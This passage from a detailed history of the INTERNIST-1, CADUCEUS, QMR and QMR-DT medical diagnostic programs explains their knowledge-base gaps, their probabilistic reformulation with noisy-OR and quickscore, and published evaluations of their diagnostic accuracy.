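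The fourth finding should make a doctor suspicious, since neither diagnosis explains it. Its import of 3 would normally keep the program running, but the published steps don't cover an important finding that appears on no profile. The user might also have been unable to enter it. Miller explains that contributors used existing official phrases where they could and created new ones when a profile needed them, so a finding that occurred only in an unlisted disease would often have had no phrase. The user would have had to leave it out, and the program would have finished with every recorded finding explained.

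The example assumes that D and E have no competitors, which was probably unusual. Henrion counts more than 40,000 associations between diseases and just over 4,000 findings, so the average finding appeared on about ten profiles. If another disease explained finding 1 and nothing else, it would compete with D. The program would then ask questions, and it might defer if D did not get far enough ahead. Deferring is less harmful than concluding the wrong disease, but the doctor would still receive a list without the right disease.

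INTERNIST-1 could sometimes give useful information about a patient whose disease was missing from its knowledge base. For example, chronic heart failure had its own profile, so the program could have diagnosed it correctly even if the patient's underlying heart disease had no profile. But heart failure would not have received a link bonus from the underlying disease, and the program might then have looked for the cause among the wrong candidates.

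### A missing finding was a smaller fault

A disease's profile could also omit one of its findings. Myers considered such omissions particularly troublesome because the finding then counted against the correct diagnosis.

Suppose a finding has an import of 4 and should have an evoking strength of 3 for the patient's disease. The disease gains 20 points if its profile lists the finding, but loses 20 if a contributor overlooked it. This 40-point difference can change the order of the candidates, but the disease can still come first if the patient's other findings support it strongly enough. If the disease has no profile, the program never considers it, however strong the evidence.

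Omitted findings were also easier to notice. When the program named the right disease, it printed the findings that this disease did not explain, and a clinician reading the list might recognize one that belonged in the disease's profile. Myers says that repeated use of the program revealed many omissions. Fixing one usually meant adding a single entry with two ratings, if the literature supported it, whereas adding an entire disease took two to four weeks of full-time reading.

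### How the builders found and filled the gaps

When INTERNIST-1 got a case wrong, the clinician in charge of the knowledge base, usually Myers, performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to check whether a gap in the knowledge base had caused the error. This required a well-documented diagnosis, such as one confirmed by biopsy, autopsy or a pathognomonic test result. Two independent reports still had to support any finding he added.

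This procedure could reveal a missing disease only after somebody had run a case of it and learned the true diagnosis. A doctor who accepted diseases D and E in the invented example would have no reason to report an error. Published CPCs avoided this problem. When the testers rejected 23 of them in 1982, they had already identified at least one missing diagnosis in each, though some of the cases may have been missing the same disease.

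The builders also looked for gaps by comparing profiles. Miller's example is a new profile for systemic candidiasis, a fungal infection that spreads through the body. The existing profile for disseminated tuberculosis included findings in the urinary and genital organs. If the candidiasis profile had none, the contributor went back to the library to find out whether candidiasis could cause them too. When a new profile added a finding to the vocabulary, the builders had to check whether the finding belonged in any older profiles.

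Very rare diseases were hard to add because nobody had published a large series of patients. For primary myocardial sarcoma, a cancer that begins in the heart muscle, the contributor had to combine reports of single patients. The same was true of Legionnaires' disease at first. The program was therefore least likely to have reliable profiles of very rare diseases, which doctors were also least likely to know.

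For a long time the work also depended heavily on Myers. Nunzia Giuse, a physician who joined the project in the 1980s, and her colleagues tested whether others could do it. Miller reports that clinical experts at seven sites each used a program that guided them through writing a profile for perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. Their profiles were remarkably similar. However, they all started from the same 109 articles, which must have made agreement easier, and the experiment covered only one disease.

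Existing profiles also had to be kept up to date. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by about 1 to 3% a year, much more slowly than the recommended treatments. The project aimed to review the literature on each disease from scratch every five to ten years, or sooner if important new information appeared. If each review took as long as writing the original profile, reviewing 576 diseases every ten years would have occupied two to four people full time, leaving them no time to add the missing diseases.

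In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) measured how much such updates changed. Five physicians who had not helped to build the original knowledge base independently updated a total of 15 QMR profiles. A review group then modified each update to produce a final version, which the researchers compared with the old profile. The updates changed 16% of all entries, or about 5 to 16 years of change at Miller's rate of 1 to 3% a year. The share varied widely between profiles, and in one the update affected 95% of the entries.

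The physicians most often changed a finding's frequency or added a new finding. Either change could alter a diagnosis. Raising a frequency from 3 to 4, for instance, increases the penalty for an absent finding from 7 points to 15. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms or physical examination results. New evidence in the medical literature was the main reason for the changes, but the physicians cited articles from as far back as 1944, so the first contributors may have overlooked some of the added findings.

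Giuse and colleagues studied only diseases that already had profiles, so their 16% measures how outdated or incomplete those profiles had become. It excludes diseases that did not yet have a profile.

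## Did redesigned versions remove the faults?

Each redesign dealt with some of the faults and kept others. Updating a disease profile could correct a frequency or add a finding, but stopping INTERNIST-1 from attributing one disease's findings to another required a different program. Pople designed CADUCEUS to reason about causes and revise its conclusions, but it needed more medical knowledge than Myers could supply. QMR kept the old knowledge base and left more of the reasoning to the physician. For QMR-DT, a group at Stanford University rebuilt the knowledge base on probability theory. QMR-DT did about as well as QMR in a test on patients with one disease, but that test could not show whether it handled several diseases better.

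### The first program and its search for causes

Before it built INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh group tried to build a program that reasoned about causes. The work started in about 1971 and grew out of Pople's doctoral research. Miller recalls that the group gave it up after a year, just as he arrived in March 1973.

The program stored its knowledge as a network of causes. Arrows led from each finding to the states of the body that could produce it, from those states to their own causes, and finally to diseases. The program followed the arrows from the patient's findings and looked for a point where the paths met. A disease at that point would explain all the findings.

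Pople explains why this took so long. Even in his simplified network, a disease could be five steps from a finding, and in a fuller one it might be a dozen. If every state had three possible causes, a single finding would lead to 243 five-step paths, or more than 530,000 twelve-step paths. The program had to search this way from each finding and then compare the results. If the patient had two independent diseases or a stray finding, the paths might never meet, and the search had no natural stopping point.

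A program could not settle some steps in order. Doctors classify shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, partly by its cause. A program that had reached "shock" could not determine which kind the patient had until it looked further along the path, to a heart attack, blood loss or an infection.

INTERNIST-1 escaped these problems by leaving out most of the intermediate steps.

### How CADUCEUS would have worked

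Pople's design for CADUCEUS put the intermediate steps back and added ways to search them quickly. It differed from INTERNIST-1 in four main respects.

First, the program could identify a state of the body before identifying the disease. Swollen veins around the navel, for example, show that a patient has portal hypertension, but not what caused it. Pople called this kind of finding a constrictor, because it narrows the range of possible diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 had profiles for a few such states, while CADUCEUS was to have them throughout.

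Second, a disease could belong to every category that applied to it. Viral hepatitis could be classified as both an inflammation of the liver and a viral infection, which the strict hierarchy in INTERNIST-1 did not allow.

The third change was a set of shortcuts, which Pople called planning links. A planning link ran from a finding to the narrowest category that covered all its possible causes in one part of the classification. One link from jaundice led to diseases of the liver and bile ducts, as did one from pallor. When links from two findings led to the same category, the program would tentatively assign the findings a common explanation. Only then would it examine the detailed steps underneath to see whether such an explanation existed. The first program had searched every path for a meeting point, whereas CADUCEUS would use the shared category to narrow the search.

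Finally, the program would keep several versions of the case side by side. In Pople's example, it has established that a patient has pallor, bleeding in the gut, raised bilirubin and portal hypertension. It first treats these as four separate problems, then tries joining them. In one version, the portal hypertension caused the bleeding, and the blood loss caused the pallor. The program prefers versions that leave fewer separate problems, on the principle that simpler explanations are better.

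If a doctor then examines the patient's esophagus and finds no varices, the program rejects every version in which portal hypertension caused the bleeding, because those versions all depend on varices. In the example, this removes five of the nine combined versions, including the three that had looked best. Unlike INTERNIST-1, the program can then return to versions in which the bleeding is a separate problem, and a peptic ulcer becomes a possible cause.

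The design therefore addressed the program's worst faults on patients with several diseases. It could consider related problems together, make an explanation depend on an intermediate state, and undo a mistaken combination. The search would end only when it had settled every problem without relying on an assumed combination. Pople also expected intermediate states to let a program account for time by checking whether a disease's early stage had come before its active stage.

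However, Pople demonstrated all this on a small part of liver and stomach medicine. His chapter shows how the method should behave in a few invented situations, but gives no figures for how often CADUCEUS reached the right diagnosis.

### Why the work on CADUCEUS stalled

Pople had first hoped to derive the new structures automatically from the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, but this didn't work. The strict hierarchy put related diseases in different categories, which hid many of the constrictor relationships. The knowledge base also lacked the mechanisms of disease, so someone with medical expertise would have to add them by hand.

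The project divided in the mid-1980s. Pople and his colleagues continued with the new methods of reasoning under the names INTERNIST-II and CADUCEUS. Myers soon became frustrated with how much work these methods required, because published reports seldom gave the details of timing and severity. According to Miller, Myers said he had already spent a person-decade on the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base and did not have another "person-century" of work left in his lifetime.

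The remark was not a careful estimate, but the scale is plausible. The simpler knowledge base contained very few intermediate states, yet by 2010 it had taken about 50 person-years to build and maintain. Miller and Myers chose to keep it as it was and build QMR around it.

### What QMR changed

QMR's builders started from the observation that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability in a difficult case. A doctor might need help with one part of the problem and could do the rest without a program taking over the whole case for an hour or more.

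Middleton, Shwe and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991) that INTERNIST-1 worked through the diseases in turn, while QMR scored them once and then gave the physician other ways to examine the case. QMR printed a ranked list of diseases and a set of "unifying hypotheses", each consisting of a main diagnosis and diseases that might have led to it or followed from it.

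The Relationships function applied a similar idea to a few findings that the physician selected. In the earlier example, it suggested rheumatoid arthritis with two complications.

QMR's function for finding sets of related diseases addressed tunnel vision because it could find a linked pair without first concluding either disease. Another function used the links between diseases to screen for complications. If a physician entered diabetes, QMR listed findings that would suggest damage to the eyes, kidneys or arteries of the heart.

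But the physician had to choose which findings belonged together, which is one of the hardest parts of diagnosing a patient with several diseases. INTERNIST-1 had tried to do this with its partition rule. If the physician left out an important finding, the Relationships function could not add it back. The function looked for related diseases, so it was probably also less useful when the patient's diseases were unrelated.

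QMR kept the form of the knowledge base, so a disease's profile still mixed its causes with its effects. In INTERNIST-1, the first disease the program concluded received all the credit for a shared finding. QMR scored all the diseases once, which introduced the opposite weakness. Heckerman and Shwe note in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993, reissued 2013) that QMR's scoring is equivalent to a probability model that considers each disease in isolation. In such a model, two diseases that explain the same finding both get full credit for it, even if one is enough to account for it.

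### How QMR-DT shared a finding between diseases

The Stanford group wanted a model in which a disease could partly explain a finding. *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (1990), by Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, describes the result, QMR-DT. DT stands for "decision-theoretic", because the group eventually hoped to use the probabilities to choose tests and treatments.

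They converted the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, as it stood in about 1986, into a two-layer network with 534 diseases in the upper layer and 4,040 findings in the lower. An arrow ran from each disease to every finding on its profile, for a total of 40,740 arrows.

QMR-DT gave each disease a prior probability, the chance that a patient has it before the program considers any findings. It therefore counted how common a disease was only once, whereas INTERNIST-1 had counted it again with every finding. The group estimated the prior probabilities from records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984, but only about 60% of the disease names closely matched a category in the hospital statistics.

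The group gave each arrow the probability that the disease would produce the finding. They used figures from Miller to convert the old frequency ratings of 1 to 5 into probabilities of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985.

The model assumed that having one disease does not make another more or less likely. It also assumed that each disease that can cause a finding does so independently of the others. This arrangement is called a noisy-OR, because one cause is enough to produce the finding ("OR") but sometimes fails to produce it ("noisy").

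A finding may also appear when none of the patient's listed diseases has produced it. The test result may be false, or the patient may have a disease that is missing from the knowledge base. The leak probability covers these possibilities. A finding is then absent only if every possible source has failed to produce it:

P(finding present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each of the patient's diseases produces the finding. Suppose the leak is 0.01 and the patient has two diseases, which produce the finding with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The chance that neither the leak nor either disease produces the finding is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.396, so the finding is about 60% likely to be present.

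This changes what happens to a finding that two diseases can explain. In the earlier example of diseases A and B, INTERNIST-1 attributed finding X to A and then ignored it as evidence of B, its real cause. Suppose A produces X in 2.5% of patients and B produces it in 80%, again with a leak of 0.01. If the patient doesn't have A, X multiplies the odds of B by about 80. If the patient certainly has A, the chance of X is 3.5% without B and 81% with B, so X still multiplies the odds of B by about 23. If A produced X in 80% of patients, the multiplier would fall to about 1.2, because A would already explain X well.

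How much credit a disease gets for a finding therefore depends on how well the other disease explains that finding, not on which disease the program considers first, because QMR-DT doesn't settle on diseases one after another.

### What the leak does

The leak also allowed for the possibility, missing from INTERNIST-1, that none of the program's diseases was responsible for a finding. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, the disease produces a finding half the time, and the leak is 0.01. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and about 50 of them have the finding. Of the other 99,900, about 1,000 have the finding through the leak. About 50 of the 1,050 patients with the finding, or roughly 5%, therefore have the disease.

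INTERNIST-1 would conclude at once that a patient had a disease if no other disease competed with it, however weak the evidence. When the evidence is weak, QMR-DT would report that the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

The result is sensitive to the size of the leak. With QMR-DT's average leak of about 0.0018, the same finding would raise the probability of the disease to about 22%. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996, reissued 2013), show that the leak limits how strongly a finding can support a disease, and that a smaller leak allows stronger support. An absent finding doesn't involve the leak, because the finding would be present if the leak had occurred.

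The leak only partly solved the problem of diseases that had no profile. The model treats leaks in different findings as independent, but a missing disease produces several findings together. If the patient in the example has two such findings, each with a leak of 0.01 and each on the profile of the same listed disease, the probability of that disease rises from 5% to 72%. With three findings, it is 99%. The program could therefore still assign a high probability to the wrong disease when a missing disease shared three findings with a listed one.

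### Why exact answers took so long

QMR-DT allowed a patient to have any combination of its 534 diseases, which made 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and Cooper calculated in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation* (1990, reissued 2013) that adding up the probabilities of these combinations directly would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a computer capable of 100 billion multiplications a second.

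Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989, reissued 2013) describes a much faster method, called quickscore, which treats absent findings differently from present ones. If a finding is absent, every disease has failed to produce it, so the program can calculate each disease's chance of not producing it separately and multiply the results. This takes 534 short calculations instead of 2⁵³⁴ combinations.

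A present finding is harder, because any of the diseases might have produced it, alone or with others. Quickscore handles it by subtraction. The chance that one finding is present is 1 minus the chance that it is absent. For two findings, the rule is:

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

The right side of the equation contains only probabilities of absent findings, which are easy to calculate. But the number of terms doubles with each additional present finding, so two present findings need four terms and ten need 1,024. Absent findings add little work because the program can include them in every term.

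On a Macintosh II, a personal computer of the time, quickscore could usually handle nine positive findings in less than a minute. Heckerman also ran it on about 400 of the Pittsburgh group's classic textbook cases, and it finished a quarter of them in 15 minutes or less. The woman in Case 30-1969 had 50 positive findings, which would take about four million years if nine findings take one minute and each further finding doubles the time.

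Heckerman pointed out that the program could take the findings in order of importance and give a provisional answer at any stage. If it stopped early, the remaining findings would have no effect, and in a patient with two diseases they might be the ones that revealed the second.

For larger cases the group used simulation. The program repeatedly picked a random combination of diseases and weighted it by how well it accounted for the patient's findings. It started with diseases suggested by a quick preliminary calculation and gradually concentrated on those that appeared in highly weighted combinations. After many thousands of trials, it estimated the probability of a disease from the total weight of the combinations that included it, but it did not measure the error in that estimate.

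### The test on patients with one disease

Middleton and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR, starting with 62 cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a publisher of continuing education for doctors. They excluded 15 cases whose diagnosis was missing from QMR's knowledge base and another six whose diagnosis was missing from the older INTERNIST-1 version. They also excluded the three cases with more than one disease, because they could not analyze these properly without a physician working with the program. Of the remaining 38 cases, they used 15 during development and 23 for the test.

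The cases had an average of 18 positive and 20 negative findings. The researchers entered each case once and recorded where the correct disease ranked in the program's list. They also tested three variants of the probability model. One gave every disease the same prior probability. Another gave every finding the same leak, 1 in 100,000. A third used the normal priors but assumed the patient had exactly one disease.

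| Position of the correct disease, 23 cases | QMR | QMR-DT | Equal priors | Very small leak | One disease only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Top 5 | 21 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| Top 10 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Top 20 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 23 |

QMR and QMR-DT gave the correct disease the same rank in 12 cases, QMR ranked it higher in six, and QMR-DT ranked it higher in five. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, the test could have missed a real difference in either direction.

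The test does show that the group could replace the ad hoc scoring with a consistent probability model and lose little accuracy on simple cases, which was the group's main claim. But QMR-DT was designed for patients with several diseases, and every test case had only one. The variant that assumed a single disease did slightly better than the full model, as Middleton and colleagues expected, since its assumption was true in these cases.

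The cases were also easier for the programs than most real patients would be, because the researchers kept only findings that were relevant to the diagnosis or treatment. This removed many of the stray findings that had caused problems for INTERNIST-1. On the other hand, QMR ran without the questions and answers its builders intended, and QMR-DT sometimes received an approximate term where QMR had the exact one.

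The very small leak was the only variant that did significantly worse than the full model. Diffuse esophageal spasm, a disorder of the muscle of the esophagus, fell from 4th to 445th place, and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, fell from 1st to 352nd. Such a small leak probably forces the program to explain almost every finding with a listed disease, so a correct disease that leaves one finding unexplained ranks below a worse one that explains it. But the researchers tried only one uniform value, about a twentieth of the typical leak in QMR-DT. A larger uniform leak might have worked well, so the result doesn't prove that each finding needs its own leak.

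A single finding could still mislead the new model, QMR-DT. In one case, a patient had thyroid cancer and a raised level of a thyroid hormone caused by oral contraceptives. The knowledge base did not link the raised level to either the cancer or contraceptives. QMR-DT's top diagnosis was subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid that explained the hormone level, and it ranked the cancer 57th. QMR took points off the cancer for not explaining the hormone level but still ranked it second, because most of the other evidence pointed to cancer.

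Using hospital statistics also created a new kind of error. According to the figures, 3,000 patients had left hospital with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and all of them were women. The program therefore set the prior probability for men to zero. When the researchers ran the case of a man with the disease, the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero, which no evidence could have raised. They replaced the zero with an estimate and ran the case again.

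### The tests on patients with several diseases

Shwe and Cooper ran QMR-DT on two difficult CPCs with several diseases each. They wanted to study the simulation, so they ran it for 64 hours on each case to get the best estimates they could. In one case, QMR-DT ranked the three correct diagnoses, all connected with blocked arteries or stroke, as the top three, each with a probability of at least 95%.

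The other case, which they had also used while developing the program, had five correct diagnoses.

| Correct diagnosis | Position | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acute thrombophlebitis of the legs | 2 | 99% |
| Mitral stenosis | 4 | 80% |
| Pulmonary infarction | 19 | 14% |
| Liver congestion with cell death | 61 | 1% |
| Secondary pulmonary hypertension | 211 | 0.07% |

QMR-DT ranked primary pulmonary hypertension first, with a probability of 99%. Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and it is called secondary when another disease causes it. Mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, is a well-known cause, so a doctor who had diagnosed it would expect the secondary form. QMR-DT could not take this connection into account because it contained no links between diseases. INTERNIST-1 at least gave a bonus to diseases linked to one it had already concluded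 was present.

Heckerman and Shwe later made a broader comparison. They used 20 CPCs from the *American Journal of Medicine*, of which 11 had more than one correct diagnosis. The cases had between 18 and 51 positive findings. The researchers compared three models that used the same underlying probabilities and differed only in their assumptions:

- The simple Bayes model assumed that the patient had exactly one disease.
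- The multimembership Bayes model allowed several diseases but considered each in isolation. QMR's scoring is equivalent to this model.
- The noisy-OR model, from QMR-DT, allowed diseases to share the credit for a finding.

The noisy-OR model agreed best with the correct diagnoses overall. For example, in one patient with four disorders, it gave five diseases a probability above 50%. The multimembership model gave 43 of the noisy-OR model's 50 highest-ranked diseases a probability above 50%, because it didn't limit how many diseases could account for the same findings. The simple Bayes model gave no disease a probability above 50%, because its probabilities have to add up to 100% across all diseases.

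This comparison is the most direct evidence that the noisy-OR was an improvement for patients with several diseases. But it tested only the assumption behind QMR's scoring, not the whole system, which also relied on its links and the physician using it. Heckerman and Shwe compared the models by examining the probabilities in each case, without giving an overall score. The Stanford group had already used the 20 cases to evaluate its algorithms.

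The best of the three models still made serious mistakes. In three patients with only one disorder, it ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. Heckerman and Shwe acknowledge that its probabilities differed substantially from the correct diagnoses, but add that some of these differences may not have been errors of reasoning, because a patient can have a surprising disease even when the available findings suggest a different one.

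### What QMR-DT kept

Middleton and colleagues say that QMR-DT inherited many faults from the knowledge base. It did not represent time, anatomy, the severity of a finding or the intermediate states of a disease. The INTERNIST-1 profiles did not contain this information in a usable form, and converting their ratings into probabilities could not add it.

QMR-DT also kept the double counting of related findings, because it assumed that findings are independent once the patient's diseases are known. For a patient with alcoholic hepatitis, it would set the probabilities that each of the five bilirubin findings is absent at 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If the hepatitis has not affected the patient's bilirubin, the program multiplies these together and so divides the odds of the correct diagnosis by 125. INTERNIST-1 subtracted 48 points in the same situation.

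QMR-DT handled one kind of missing finding more sensibly. In INTERNIST-1, a common but nonspecific symptom such as fever could add 1 point to a disease's score if present or subtract 15 if absent. In QMR-DT, a fever can give substantial support to a disease that often causes it, if nothing else explains the fever better. The absence of fever still divides the odds of such a disease by five.

QMR-DT also treated every finding on a disease's profile as an effect of that disease. Heckerman gives the counterexample of alcoholism, which helps cause cirrhosis rather than resulting from it. The low potassium in Case 17-1969 raises the same problem. QMR-DT would not have marked it as fully explained by the encephalopathy, so other causes could still have gained some support from it. But the program would have reversed the causal direction by treating the encephalopathy as a possible cause of the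 low potassium.

More accurate numbers would probably not have removed these faults. Henrion and colleagues took three networks for liver and bile diseases from a related knowledge base and added random errors to their probabilities. Even large errors reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. But the researchers had generated the test patients from the same knowledge base, so the patients fit its assumptions about which diseases produce which findings. The experiment shows that rough numbers can be good enough when a network's structure is right, but it could not measure the harm done by a wrong structure.

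Heckerman thought that most of the structural faults could be repaired within a probability model. Diseases and findings could have several levels of severity, and hidden states of the body could connect findings that tend to occur together. But quickscore was fast because diseases were independent of each other and findings were independent once the diseases were known. Heckerman acknowledged that it would not extend easily to a model with links between diseases or between findings. Adding hidden states would also have required collecting the kind of knowledge that Myers had decided he did not have time to collect.

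## How did QMR perform on difficult cases in later tests?

QMR ranked the correct disease among its first five in 21 of the 23 simple teaching cases that Middleton and colleagues used, but in only 35 to 40% of harder cases from real patients. This standard was more lenient than the one used in 1982, because the correct disease did not have to be ranked first.

### From a hospital service to a test of four programs

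The Pittsburgh group took a step towards a trial on new patients by setting up a consultation service that used QMR on hospital patients who were hard to diagnose. In 1989 Bankowitz, Miller and others published a prospective evaluation of the prototype. A second paper that year was about how the service affected junior doctors' approach to diagnosis. The service tested QMR together with the people who ran it, so it can't show how well the program would work for ordinary users.

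The best-known test, conducted outside the project, compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, three other diagnostic programs for internal medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1994. Iliad and Meditel calculated probabilities, while DXplain and QMR added up weights for the associations between findings and diseases. The evaluators entered the 105 cases into each program using that program's vocabulary, and each program produced a ranked list of diagnoses. The ten experts who had written the cases also listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable.

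The four programs included the correct diagnosis somewhere on their lists in 52% to 71% of cases, or about 55 to 75 of the 105 patients. No program was best on every measure. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis among its first five in 35% of cases. Even if QMR was the program that scored 52% for the whole list, it ranked the correct diagnosis sixth or lower in at least 17% of cases, or about 18 patients.

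The evaluators also asked how useful the rest of each list was. On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, so a doctor reading a list of 20 diseases would find four to seven worth considering. The programs also suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant when they saw them. This gives modest support to Myers's original hope that a computer would remind doctors of diseases they had overlooked. The support is only modest because a diagnosis can be worth considering even if the patient doesn't have the disease. In the accompanying editorial, Jerome Kassirer, the journal's editor, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C.

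In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) compared seven scores for the same four programs on each of 105 cases. The scores included the length of the program's list of diagnoses, whether the correct diagnosis was on it, and whether it was in the first ten. The programs were no more likely to find the correct diagnosis when they produced a longer list, even though a longer list has more chances to include it. One possible reason is that vague findings lengthen the list and also make the disease harder to identify.

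The length of the list can still affect the score. Cutting a list from 50 diseases to five may remove the correct diagnosis but can never add it, so the score for the whole list is always at least as high as the score for the first five.

The programs were more likely to find the correct diagnosis when their knowledge bases contained it and when their lists covered more of the experts' diagnoses. Other relationships varied by program, including the one between a list's length and the share of its entries that were relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that no single measure adequately describes a program's performance. A program can be good at including the right disease but still list many wrong ones, and a doctor would care about both.

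### 154 patients in Calgary

The most detailed figures for QMR alone come from an evaluation that physicians at Foothills Hospital in Calgary published in 1999. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients admitted to a teaching unit between 1991 and 1993. They kept the 154 who had come in with an undiagnosed illness of less than six months and whose diagnosis doctors had later confirmed.

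Two physicians extracted the information from the charts and left out the admitting doctors' impressions. Two others, who were familiar with QMR but not experts in it, independently entered the findings without knowing the diagnoses. They used only what a general internist would have known when first asked to see the patient. A case counted as a success if QMR put the correct diagnosis among its first five.

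| Position of the correct diagnosis | Share of the 154 patients |
|---|---|
| First | 23% |
| First five, entries by physician A | 40% |
| First five, entries by physician B | 36% |
| Anywhere on the list | 65% |

The two users succeeded with 62 and 56 patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may still have entered different findings, since two users can reach similar totals by succeeding with different patients.

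QMR had no profile for the diseases of 17 of the 154 patients. It contained 78% of the 73 different diagnoses but covered 89% of the patients, because common diseases occurred repeatedly (12 patients had blood clots in the lungs).

Leaving out the 17 patients whose diseases QMR did not contain raises the success rates only to 45% and 41%. If the project had added profiles for those diseases, and QMR had done as well on them as on the others, each user would have succeeded with only seven or eight more patients, so most of the failures had some other cause.

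Among the few cases the Calgary physicians describe, QMR did well with a 75-year-old man who had a soft mass in his chest wall, a cough and a fever. It ranked thoracic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, first, ahead of several cancers. It also ranked lupus first for a young woman with a typical rash, joint pain and a positive antibody test, though the physicians remark that an experienced internist would probably not have asked for help with her case.

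QMR did much worse when symptoms were vague. A 42-year-old woman had nausea, aching muscles, fever and lower abdominal pain. QMR listed more than 200 diagnoses and ranked the correct one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, 156th.

Another failure involved a patient with more than one illness. A 54-year-old man with several complications of diabetes developed arthritis, fever and night sweats and became less and less alert over three days. He had a staphylococcal infection in his blood and an infected joint. QMR listed 85 diagnoses, but neither of these. The physicians thought QMR had failed because of the number of nonspecific complaints, and that a doctor would have recognized the signs of infection immediately.

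They also thought that patients with other illnesses may have lowered QMR's overall score, but they didn't report a separate success rate for these patients, so the test can't show how much harder these patients were to diagnose. The test also set one final diagnosis as the target for each patient, so it didn't measure whether QMR could find all the diseases of a patient who had several.

The amount of information available may have mattered more than any of this. In an earlier study, researchers entered 27 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into QMR, including the results of all investigations. QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five in 93% of them. The Calgary physicians suggest that their rate was lower because they used only the information available at referral. Doctors are also most likely to want help at that point, since few would consult a program after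 tests had made the diagnosis clear.

The patients also differed, so the gap between 93% and about 40% doesn't precisely measure the effect of the extra information. But it shows that a success rate is hard to interpret unless you know how far the investigation had gone when the evaluators entered the case.

### How much is a place on a long list worth?

The 1982 rules required INTERNIST-1 to give one disease as its diagnosis or at least rank it first. An evaluator who credits QMR with a correct diagnosis anywhere on its list doesn't require it to single out one disease or penalize it for listing wrong ones.

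Counting the correct disease as found wherever it appears on the list can be generous. If QMR contained the right disease, a program that printed 200 of QMR's 600 or so diseases at random would include it about a third of the time. QMR did not choose at random, and in Calgary it ranked the correct disease first in almost a quarter of cases. But the 65% also includes the woman with the abscess, although no doctor would have worked through the 155 other possibilities first. Some of those would have required tests, with added costs and risks. The Calgary physicians considered five diagnoses a practical number to investigate.

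QMR ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23% of the Calgary cases. This is the closest equivalent to the 1982 standard, by which INTERNIST-1 identified 58% of major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 received fully investigated cases whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base, and it could ask questions, so QMR's lower figure does not show that it was a much worse program. Comparing the 58% with QMR's 65% does not show that the program had improved, either.

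The longer lists suit a program meant to remind doctors of possible diagnoses, so the evaluators were right to consider diagnoses ranked below first. But counting the correct diseases on a list doesn't show whether a doctor would have picked out the right one.

### Should evaluators test the program with its user?

Miller argued that clinicians discover and solve diagnostic problems, and that programs only help them. When he designed QMR, he regarded the intelligent user as the most important part of the process. In 1996 he proposed that evaluators ask "whether the user plus the system is better than the unaided user" at a specified task (quoted in Berner, 2003, *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*).

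By this standard, a test like the one in Calgary left out most of QMR's intended uses. The users entered each case and recorded the resulting list. They did not ask QMR to criticize a diagnosis, suggest the next test or compare two diseases, and then revise their entries based on its answers. A physician might also quickly dismiss most of a long list and benefit from one unexpected suggestion. The Calgary physicians agreed that someone should study whether QMR was more effective when users repeatedly questioned it and revised their entries.

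Miller calls an evaluation "in vitro" if it uses invented cases, or real cases in an artificial setting. This type suits a new program, which might harm patients if doctors relied on it too soon. An "in vivo" evaluation follows clinicians who use the program in actual care, with safeguards. Only an in vivo evaluation can show whether a program is too clumsy for a busy doctor, or whether its advice is worth the time it takes. The 1982 test, the four-program comparison and the Calgary study were all in vitro by this definition.

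The result of testing a program and its user together depends heavily on the user. The Pittsburgh group gave free copies of QMR to physicians who attended a course of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Even highly capable clinicians could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration; they also had to enter problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales of the commercial version later faltered because buyers received too little training. A trial with well-trained volunteers could therefore give a better result than most buyers would get.

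The program's results also depend on the user's own diagnostic ability. In later research on a diagnostic program, clinicians who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get the program to display it prominently, presumably because they entered the findings that supported it. If researchers score only the program's list, they may credit the program with a diagnosis that the user largely supplied. They can avoid this mistake by comparing each physician's diagnoses before and after using the program.

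Friedman et al. (1999) ran such a comparison with 216 physicians and senior medical students, who used QMR or Iliad on difficult cases. The participants came from three academic centers that had developed neither program. They listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterward. Berner reported in 2003 that researchers still disagreed about how to put Miller's proposal into practice. They had to decide, for example, whether a physician improves by adding the correct diagnosis to a list, by moving it higher, or only by choosing it.

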